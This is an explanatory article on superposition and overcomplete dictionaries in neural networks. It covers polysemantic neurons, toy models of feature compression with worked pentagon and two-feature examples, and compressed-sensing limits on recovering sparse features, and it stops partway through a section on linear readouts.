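# Superposition and overcomplete dictionaries: why neurons mix features, and whether wider dictionaries recover them

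## Neurons, features and the search for the right unit

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, because each property has its own pattern spread over many neurons and these patterns overlap. Researchers proposed it to explain why many single neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If the hypothesis holds, a list of more patterns than there are neurons (an "overcomplete dictionary") might describe the network better than the individual neurons do.

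Superposition is studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use the numbers inside a trained network to work out how it computes. Researchers must first choose a unit of analysis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even methods reputed to assume little make this choice, and that studying neurons one at a time will reveal little if the network stores its information along directions that do not line up with individual neurons.

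### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron is a single unit that takes in numbers from other units and outputs one number, its activation (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. The neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one token at a time.

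Take a toy MLP layer with three neurons and a residual stream of only two numbers, currently (2, 1). Each neuron multiplies those numbers by its own input weights and adds up the results:

- the first neuron has weights (1, −1) and gets 2 − 1 = 1
- the second has weights (−1, 1) and gets −2 + 1 = −1
- the third has weights (0.5, 1) and gets 1 + 1 = 2

Next the layer applies a nonlinearity, a function that acts on each neuron separately. A common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result here is (1, 0, 2), the layer's activation vector for this token. Each neuron then adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. The second neuron adds nothing because its activation is zero. If the first neuron has output weights (0, 1) and the third has (−1, 0.5), the layer adds (0, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0.5) = (−2, 2), and the stream goes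 from (2, 1) to (0, 3).

Real layers have the same parts, but far more of them. We can also picture an activation vector as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. With three neurons, the vector (1, 0, 2) points between the first axis and the third.

### Two neurons with mixed meanings

It would be convenient if each neuron in a network stood for one recognisable thing, and some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They supported the claim with seven kinds of evidence, including a hand-built replacement circuit that largely mimicked the original neurons.

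The same network contains neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something in common using feature visualization, which adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that the neuron was not responding to a subtle shared trait. In October 2026, Cammarata rejected this reading, which the 2020 essay had helped to make famous, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The new explanation, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

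For a second standard example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a small language model, a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, which have no obvious property in common that would explain the response.

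Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make a network harder to interpret because interpretability depends on tracing connections. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately. The problem also seemed widespread. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

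That number depends on the explainer as well as the neurons, though, because "unrelated" is a judgement and the person judging may lack the relevant concept. A reply to the same post gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and inspects a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty, that the label can depend on what counts as a single concept.

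### Features, directions and dictionaries

If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual alternative is the feature, a variable that the network represents, such as "this text is French". There is no agreed precise definition. The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a feature very loosely, as any function that assigns a single number to each input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, object that this is too broad, because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature when it looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". They also consider restricting the term to properties that humans understand. But a network that predicts protein structures may have learned a chemical regularity that no chemist has a name for, and it would be odd to exclude that by definition. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.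 They concede that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that neurons would each represent a single feature if there were enough of them.

Another source of confusion is that many researchers also use "feature" for the entries of a dictionary trained on a network's activations. This implies that the dictionary has found what the network represents, but an entry may match a feature of the network, part of one, or nothing in particular. "Latent" is a safer word for these entries.

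Most work on superposition starts from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has a direction in activation space, that the feature's strength sets how far the activation vector moves along that direction, and that several features combine by plain addition. In symbols:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, each w is a feature direction and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Doubling f₁ doubles the first contribution and leaves the others unchanged. Only the way the features combine has to be linear, and computing a feature's strength, such as whether a text is French, can be arbitrarily complicated. Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect this arrangement. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can extract a linearly stored feature in one step.

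A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs. Features for Korean text and HTTP requests are sparse, for example, because most text is neither. Superposition means that a layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Their directions cannot all be perpendicular, because a space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Reading off one feature therefore picks up a false signal from other active features whose directions overlap with its own. This false signal is called interference, and sparsity keeps it tolerable because overlapping features are rarely active at the same time.

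An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, and each vector combines only a few of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, at 120° to each other, so there are three features but only two dimensions. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so the point alone doesn't determine the colour. If each colour may use at most two of the three arrows, each point corresponds to only one colour, but the scheme cannot represent salmon or white.

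### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it, though people often treat them as the same thing. Two neurons have room for two features, say "French" and "about cooking". If each feature starts with its own neuron and we rotate both feature directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, even though there is no superposition.

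| Input | Activations, features on the neuron axes | Activations, features turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| French only, strength 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Cooking only, strength 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| French at 2, cooking at 1 | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |

After the turn, both neurons respond to both features, so each looks mixed when inspected alone. (A ReLU would not allow the negative value, but the activations in many current language models can go below zero.) The two feature directions are still perpendicular, so the turn has lost no information and caused no interference. The strength of "French" in the last row can be read by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction and adding the results, and 0.71 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71 gives 2, up to rounding. The same operation with the cooking direction gives 1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in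 Neural Networks*, use this case to argue that superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions, without reference to neurons. Their definition requires that every feature in the set overlaps with at least one other, and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error.

Nothing about the residual stream encourages features to line up with its axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the whole stream by any invertible matrix, then undoing this in the weights that follow, would produce an identical network with completely different axes. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes what they call a privileged basis. This encourages features to align with neurons but does not force them to. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the freedom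 to change axes to explain some odd neurons in the image classifier ResNet50, one of which responds to lipstick and wild boars.

Neurons can also mix features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which very few neurons, in the extreme case one, could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain this, they consider one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must divide its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two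 candidates left and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Nothing downstream can recover whether A or B occurred, so this does not count as superposition.

The distinction determines which methods can recover the features. If the features are only rotated away from the neuron axes, another rotation can realign them, and much of the older research on "disentangling" representations addressed this easier problem. If there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can align them all, and recovering them requires an overcomplete dictionary. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two but still offers the guess that superposition causes a substantial share of polysemanticity in practice, though it acknowledges having no clear demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

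### Where the ideas came from

Neuroscientists debated the same choice long before transformers existed. At one extreme, each concept has its own cell. The term "grandmother cell" began as a joke about this idea. The best-known apparent example is a human neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount that it also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. In the rival view, called distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many cells, and each cell takes part in many patterns. Geoffrey Hinton was discussing related questions for artificial networks by the early 1980s.

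The idea of a sparse dictionary also comes partly from the study of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a set of patterns to rebuild small patches of natural photographs, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. The resulting patterns were short, oriented edges, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field soon extended the method to overcomplete dictionaries.

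The idea that directions can have meanings became familiar through word vectors, the lists of numbers that a model learns for each word. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though gender were a direction that could be added or subtracted. Later work treated the vector for a word with several senses as a sum of directions, one per sense.

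Olah and colleagues brought these strands together in 2020. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, and they used the name "superposition" for a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons that mostly detected dogs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in small networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a wide dictionary by rebuilding activation vectors from a few active latents. They left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. By then much of the field had moved away from neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, attribute the move to polysemanticity, to representations of a concept that seemed to change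 from layer to layer, and to facts that seemed to spread over many neurons. Some researchers are now returning to neurons, as the paper's title suggests.

### Five views and three questions

There are now five positions on what the parts of a network are.

- On the superposition view, networks store more sparse features than they have neurons, along overlapping directions, and a wide enough dictionary can recover them.
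- Defenders of neurons hold that these are already good units, and that most of the apparent muddle comes from weak tools, flawed architectures and related meanings that researchers mistook for unrelated ones.
- Others think that many features are shapes, such as circles or curved surfaces, which a dictionary of single directions chops into pieces.
- A fourth camp looks for the units in the weights, on the grounds that the weights do the computing and activations are only its results.
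- The most modest position treats a dictionary as a tool, useful for some jobs and not for others, with no claim that its latents are the network's true parts.

They disagree on three questions: whether trained networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, whether wider dictionaries converge on one set of features, and whether the network uses the features a dictionary finds.

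## How a layer can store more features than it has neurons

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to check directly whether a layer holds more features than it has neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on features they had defined themselves. The networks had to compress these features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. The researchers examined which features the networks preserved and which directions in the layer represented them. Most later theory of superposition studies this "toy model" or a close variant.

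### The toy model

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature's strength. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Calculations are easier with p = 1 − S, the chance that a feature is active.

The network first compresses x into a hidden vector h of only m numbers, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and the column wᵢ is the direction of feature i. So h is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, which is the form that the linear representation hypothesis assumes. The network then tries to rebuild the input:

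x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, and multiplying h by it compares h with each feature direction in turn. For feature i, the number that enters the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the feature's own signal, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference from other features, where wᵢ·wⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. The bias bᵢ is a constant. If it is negative, the ReLU discards signals too weak to overcome it. If the network does not store a feature, a positive bias lets it always output that feature's average value.

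Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of this loss over many inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. It reflects that some features help a real network with its task far more than others.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU, which keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends heavily on sparsity. One set of runs used 20 features, five hidden dimensions and importances that fell by 30% from each feature to the next. When the features were dense, the network kept the top five, as the linear version would. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share directions, and eventually the most important ones did too.

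### Five features in two dimensions

In a small example, a network with a two-dimensional hidden layer receives five features of differing importance. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

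We can work through the pentagon by hand. Number the features 1 to 5 around it and give every direction length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. Non-neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. Set every bias to −0.309, just enough to cancel the leak between neighbours. The readouts for features at full strength are:

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
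|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network identifies it but outputs a value that is a bit low, 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. When two neighbours are active, each raises the other's output by 0.309, which cancels the bias, so both come back as 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1. When two non-neighbours are active, the network misses both, because each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. It also wrongly reports feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, because that feature receives 0.309 from each side and still has 0.309 left after the bias.

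Sparsity makes this failure rare. If each of the five features is active independently with probability p, inputs with one active feature outnumber inputs with exactly two active, non-neighbouring features by (1 − p) to p. That is 19 to 1 for p = 0.05 and 99 to 1 for p = 0.01. At p = 0.5 the two are equally common, so the pentagon would be a poor choice.

The threshold also zeroes out any active feature with strength below 0.309, even when no other feature is active. Trained networks partly compensate by changing the lengths of the directions. With length 1.20 and bias −0.447, a single feature at full strength is reconstructed as exactly 1, but two active neighbours are reconstructed too high, at about 1.45 each.

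### The benefit of a feature against the cost of interference

Why does the ReLU make such a difference? For the linear version, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks and get a loss of roughly this form:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. With two equally important features and one dimension, dropping one feature gives a total of 1. Storing them in opposite directions, as 1 and −1, reduces the first sum to 0 but raises the second to 2, because each feature interferes with the other. Shrinking both directions to length 0.71 lowers the total to 1, the same as dropping a feature. In a linear network, adding features beyond the number of dimensions never lowers the total.

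With the ReLU, the corresponding loss for inputs with a single active feature at full strength is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU now removes negative overlaps, so they add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps too. The opposed pair has a loss of 0. If all five features are equally important, the pentagon of length-1 directions has a loss of 5 × 0.309² ≈ 0.48, while two opposed pairs with the fifth feature dropped have a loss of 1.

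These sums leave out inputs with several active features, where interference adds up and can also distort the active features. But the chance that k particular features are all active is pᵏ, so single-feature inputs dominate the loss as p shrinks, which is why superposition works better when features are sparse.

### Two features in one dimension

The same trade-off produces abrupt changes in what a network stores. Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest case, with two features and one hidden number. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They compared the results with the exact losses of three simple solutions: keep only feature 1 (W = [1, 0]), keep only feature 2 (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite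 directions (W = [1, −1]).

A simplified version, which Shi and colleagues work out for two equally important features, shows why the change is sudden. Let each feature be either 0 or 1, with no bias. The shared code stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It is right when neither feature is active and when exactly one is. When both are active, h = 0 and the network reads both as absent, which happens with probability p². If feature 2 has importance I, the expected losses are:

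- dropping feature 2 costs Ip
- dropping feature 1 costs p
- sharing the dimension costs (1 + I)p²

If the two features are equally important, sharing gives a lower loss when p is below one half. If one is ten times as important as the other, sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below 1/11, because interference with the more important feature adds more to the loss. As p falls below the threshold, the two loss curves cross and the best weights jump from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They found the same kind of boundaries with three features in two dimensions, where the best weights also depend on which two features form the opposed pair.

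In a comment published with the paper of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that one of the transitions is continuous. The best weights change gradually from one solution to another, which accounts for a blurry region in the diagram. The exact solution also has an additional phase that is not among the three candidates. When sparsity is low and both features are important, the best weights are about 0.71 for both, in the same direction, so the network stores a blend of the features and cannot recover them separately. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions.

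The two-feature case also settles what a linear readout can recover. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that a readout explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The two features contribute equally and independently to h, so half of its variance comes from each. The best linear readout of either feature therefore reaches an R² of only ½, and greater sparsity does not help. For the ReLU readout,

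R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and approaches 1 as the features become sparser. (For p above ⅓ the linear readout is the better of the two.) This matters in practice because researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout that they train to predict a chosen property. A poor score need not mean that the feature is absent.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

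With many features, the sharing takes on surprisingly regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and asked how much of a dimension each feature gets. Their measure is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. Each half of an opposed pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½. For a pentagon of length-1 directions the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension.

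One might expect the average to slide smoothly downwards as sparsity rises. Instead it lingers at ½ over a wide range, because networks settle into opposed pairs. The values for individual features cluster at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

| Shape | Features and dimensions | Overlap between directions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
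| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.309 or −0.809 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 in 3 | several values | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere, because once the set of stored features is fixed, reducing interference amounts to spreading points over a sphere. Larger arrangements often consist of small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere with each other. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and an opposed pair perpendicular to it.

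If one feature differs from the rest, the shape distorts gradually and then changes abruptly. In a pentagon of features that are each active 5% of the time, making one rarer causes the others to move closer to it. When it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stops representing it, and the remaining four form two opposed pairs.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a theory of these shapes. Trained toy models use nearly all their capacity, meaning the dimensions allotted to each feature add up to about the number of hidden dimensions. When this holds, the features form groups that cover their subspaces evenly, and these arrangements are stable under further training.

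There are two reasons to be careful with the shapes. First, features can appear to share dimensions because training stopped too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a test with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, where every feature could have its own dimension. After a first round of training, about 8% of features still shared dimensions at 95% sparsity, and about 82% did at 99%. The cause was under-training, so any replication with very sparse features should check for it. Second, the shapes depend on the details of the network. Shi and colleagues note that a related model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large shared block where the ReLU model forms small polygons and polyhedra. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that some of the geometry was peculiar to their own model.

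### When features occur together

Unlike the features considered so far, real features are not independent. An image with fur in it probably has ears in it too. Elhage and colleagues tried groups of features that always switch on together and groups in which only one can be active at a time. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, which works because an opposed pair fails only when both features are active. Features that occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. When space was tighter still, the network merged them and stored only their combination.

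They saw this merging with three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When each pair was active on less than about 5% of inputs, the six feature directions formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair next to each other. As the pairs became active more often, they merged one at a time, and all three had merged by around 25%.

Correlations between features also affect whether separate training runs arrange them the same way. For each kind of data, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between pairs of features across ten networks. When the features were independent, the correlation of these angles between networks was about 0.17, so which features became neighbours depended mostly on chance during training. When correlations ran through the whole set of features, it was between 0.80 and 0.92.

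Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference, which is harmful or at best harmless in the cases above, can also help. They kept the toy model but replaced its random inputs with data from Wikipedia passages. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as "the", appeared in a passage. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and the trained network gave them overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" counted as evidence for "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative bias still suppressed most false positives.

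When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network could barely reconstruct it. In real passages, it reconstructed the word with an R² above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test passages containing it. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and a linear readout could recover the months with an R² of 0.98. The cap of ½ for two independent features does not apply here, because words that occur together share some information.

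Such arrangements were most common when the hidden layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights, as language-model training usually does. This is because filtering interference with the ReLU requires a direction of roughly length 1 for every feature, while a code that exploits correlations can use much smaller weights. Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a version with 800 hidden dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to their chosen standard, while 4,073 others required a nonlinear one. So the pentagon, with its directions spread as far apart as possible, is probably a poor picture of features in text, where related features may well lie close together.

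### Thousands of features

Training may not find the best possible code, so experiments alone can't show whether features should share dimensions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved that sharing is better for very sparse features. To simplify the mathematics, they left out the bias, used feature values that were equally likely to be positive or negative, and replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. With the cube, m hidden dimensions, and features that are each active with probability p, a linear network or a code without overlaps can reduce the loss by at most about pm. When there are more than m³ features and p is below 1/m³, the best overlapping code reduces it by about pm³. For ten dimensions, this is roughly a hundredfold improvement, up to a constant factor. For denser features, their upper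 and lower bounds don't match, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the ReLU model with 10,000 equally important features, 50 of them active on an average input, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with directions of ordinary length and a group with directions of almost zero length. The network therefore ignored the second group, even though its features were statistically identical to the rest. As width increased, the ignored group shrank and finally disappeared, which Guo and colleagues call a transition from partial to full representation.

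To see why it happens, compare the two options for one feature. Ignoring it costs an amount that does not depend on the width of the network. Storing it exposes it to interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. The two costs balance at a critical width of about

m* ∼ E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. With the values above, E log(n/E) is about 265, though the true threshold can differ from this by a constant factor. The same expression appears in the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

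In networks much narrower than the transition width m*, most of the loss comes from ignored features, so it doubles when the number of active features doubles and hardly depends on width. In networks much wider than m*, interference is the main source of error. Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it.

The partial phase still involves superposition, since even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. To explain this, Guo and colleagues start with a code in which m features each have their own dimension, then add one more feature in the direction opposite an existing one. The benefit is proportional to p, the chance that the new feature is active, while the harm is proportional to p², the chance that both are active. When p is small, the benefit always exceeds the harm. The overall transition is gradual,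 with the share of stored features rising smoothly to 100%, unlike the jump in the two-feature case.

Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others. The network then stored the frequent ones first and gave them more room. Representing every feature took a wider network than with equal frequencies, but the loss was lower at any given width. Their theory treats interference as random noise from a bell curve, which slightly overestimates the loss at realistic sizes. It covers correlations only in a simple, symmetrical form, so it explains little about the clusters that Prieto and colleagues found.

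### From directions to neurons

No nonlinearity acts on the toy model's hidden values, so they are not quite neurons in the usual sense. Their axes have no special meaning, as in a residual stream, which makes the model less suited to describing an MLP layer.

Elhage and colleagues therefore tried a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), using ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the best one. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active about 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features had a neuron each and three others shared the remaining two. When they were active 4% of the time or less, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. So a layer can contain both single-feature and mixed neurons,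 and sparser features lead to more mixing. The weakness of this version is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task, and the network will learn to bypass it if it can. In a follow-up, the neurons had to compute absolute values, and the networks could also do this with features in superposition.

### What the toy model assumes

The basic results for small networks are solid, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere reproduced them soon after publication. The results show that ordinary training can produce superposition in a case where we know every feature and can check. But much of what people want to know about real networks is built into the model as an assumption.

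In the toy model, the experimenters choose the features and how many there are. In a language model we know neither x nor W, and the toy model does not show that a dictionary trained on the activations would recover them. The toy model's features are also linear by construction, since h = Wx only adds up directions, so it cannot show whether a real network stores months, colours or grammar as directions or as something more complicated.

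The assumption that features are independent is easier to relax, and doing so changes the geometry considerably. The sparsity and relative importance of features are also inputs to the toy model. They determine whether features share dimensions at all, and nobody has measured them for the true features of a language model. Finally, the toy model has to reconstruct every feature it receives. A language model only has to predict text, so it could discard a feature that doesn't help with prediction, or compute it only when needed. Elhage and colleagues concluded that neural networks show superposition in at least some regimes, but that it was very unclear how much of the toy model's behavior carries over to real networks.

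## When sparse features can be recovered from fewer neurons

If a layer stores its features along overlapping directions, whether we can recover them from the activations depends on whether we already know those directions. If we do, we only have to work out which features are active on a given input and how strongly, which is the problem of compressed sensing. In a real network, we also have to learn the directions from a large collection of activation vectors, which is dictionary learning. Both subjects are older than language models, and the argument for a wide dictionary draws on both.

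Below, n is the number of features, d is the number of dimensions (m in the toy model), and k is the largest number of features active on any one input. The running example has 4,096 features in 512 dimensions.

### More unknowns than equations

An activation vector h = Wx supplies one equation per dimension, and the unknowns are the n feature strengths. With 512 equations and 4,096 unknowns there are infinitely many solutions. The three-colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows how sparsity can single one out. The arrows for red, green and blue add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three strengths leaves the point where it is. Every solution for a given point therefore has the form

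(r + t, g + t, b + t)

Dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and salmon (1, ⅔, ⅔) coincide because adding t = ⅔ to each strength in dark red gives salmon. But if no strength can be negative and at most two can be nonzero, the smallest strength must be zero, which determines t.

If strengths could be negative, the point would determine the colour only when a single arrow is active. For example, purple is (1, 0, 1), and adding t = −1 to each strength gives (0, −1, 0), so red plus blue lands on the same point as minus green.

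The same reasoning gives the general rule. If two different lists with at most k active features produce the same activation vector, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and W maps it to zero. The strengths are therefore unique exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this the spark condition. It requires at least 2k dimensions, so 512 dimensions could in principle determine 256 active features. But we can't find them by trying every combination, because there are about 5 × 10³⁴ ways to choose just 12 features out of 4,096.

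### What coherence guarantees

Nor can we check every set of 2k directions for independence. A common shortcut is to look only at pairs. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions, and with more directions than dimensions it can't be zero. Shi and colleagues derive the limit from a total: the squared overlaps of n unit-length directions in d dimensions add up to at least n(n − d)/d. Spread evenly over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, this gives

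μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.041. If the directions reached this bound, every pair would be within 2.4° of perpendicular.

Low coherence protects against collisions. Suppose s unit-length directions, each with a nonzero strength, cancel to zero, and consider the one with the largest strength. The other s − 1 have to offset it, and each can offset at most a fraction μ of it, so s must be at least 1 + 1/μ. Two lists with k active features differ in at most 2k places, so they can't collide if

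k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that under this condition a practical algorithm also finds the right list. If a dictionary reached the bound of 0.041, the guarantee would cover 12 active features.

Random directions do far worse on this test. The largest overlap among their more than eight million pairs is around 0.23, which reduces the guarantee to two active features. The guarantee is this pessimistic mostly because the test treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest one.

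### Sparse optimisation

The practical algorithm is basis pursuit, which picks the list z with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that satisfy Wz = h. For the dark red point this sum is |⅓ + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the algorithm returns dark red without trying combinations of colours.

A better analysis looks at whole groups of directions instead of pairs. It asks whether every small group behaves almost like a perpendicular set, so that combining its members roughly preserves lengths (the restricted isometry property). Random directions very probably have this property when d is at least a constant times

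k log(n/k)

and basis pursuit then recovers every list with k active features exactly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, take this result from 2006 as their starting point. For 12 active features out of 4,096 the expression is about 70. With four million features it is still only about 153, so the total number of features matters much less than the number active at once.

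The same expression gives the width at which the toy models of Guo and colleagues began to represent every feature. To explain this match, they suggest that storing all its features may stop benefiting a model at about the width where a single thresholding step can no longer recover them.

### What a single layer can read

A neuron in the next layer takes one weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity, rather than running basis pursuit. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that the network stores features by adding up directions, and that a fixed linear readout can recover each feature's strength. Satisfying the second claim requires more neurons.

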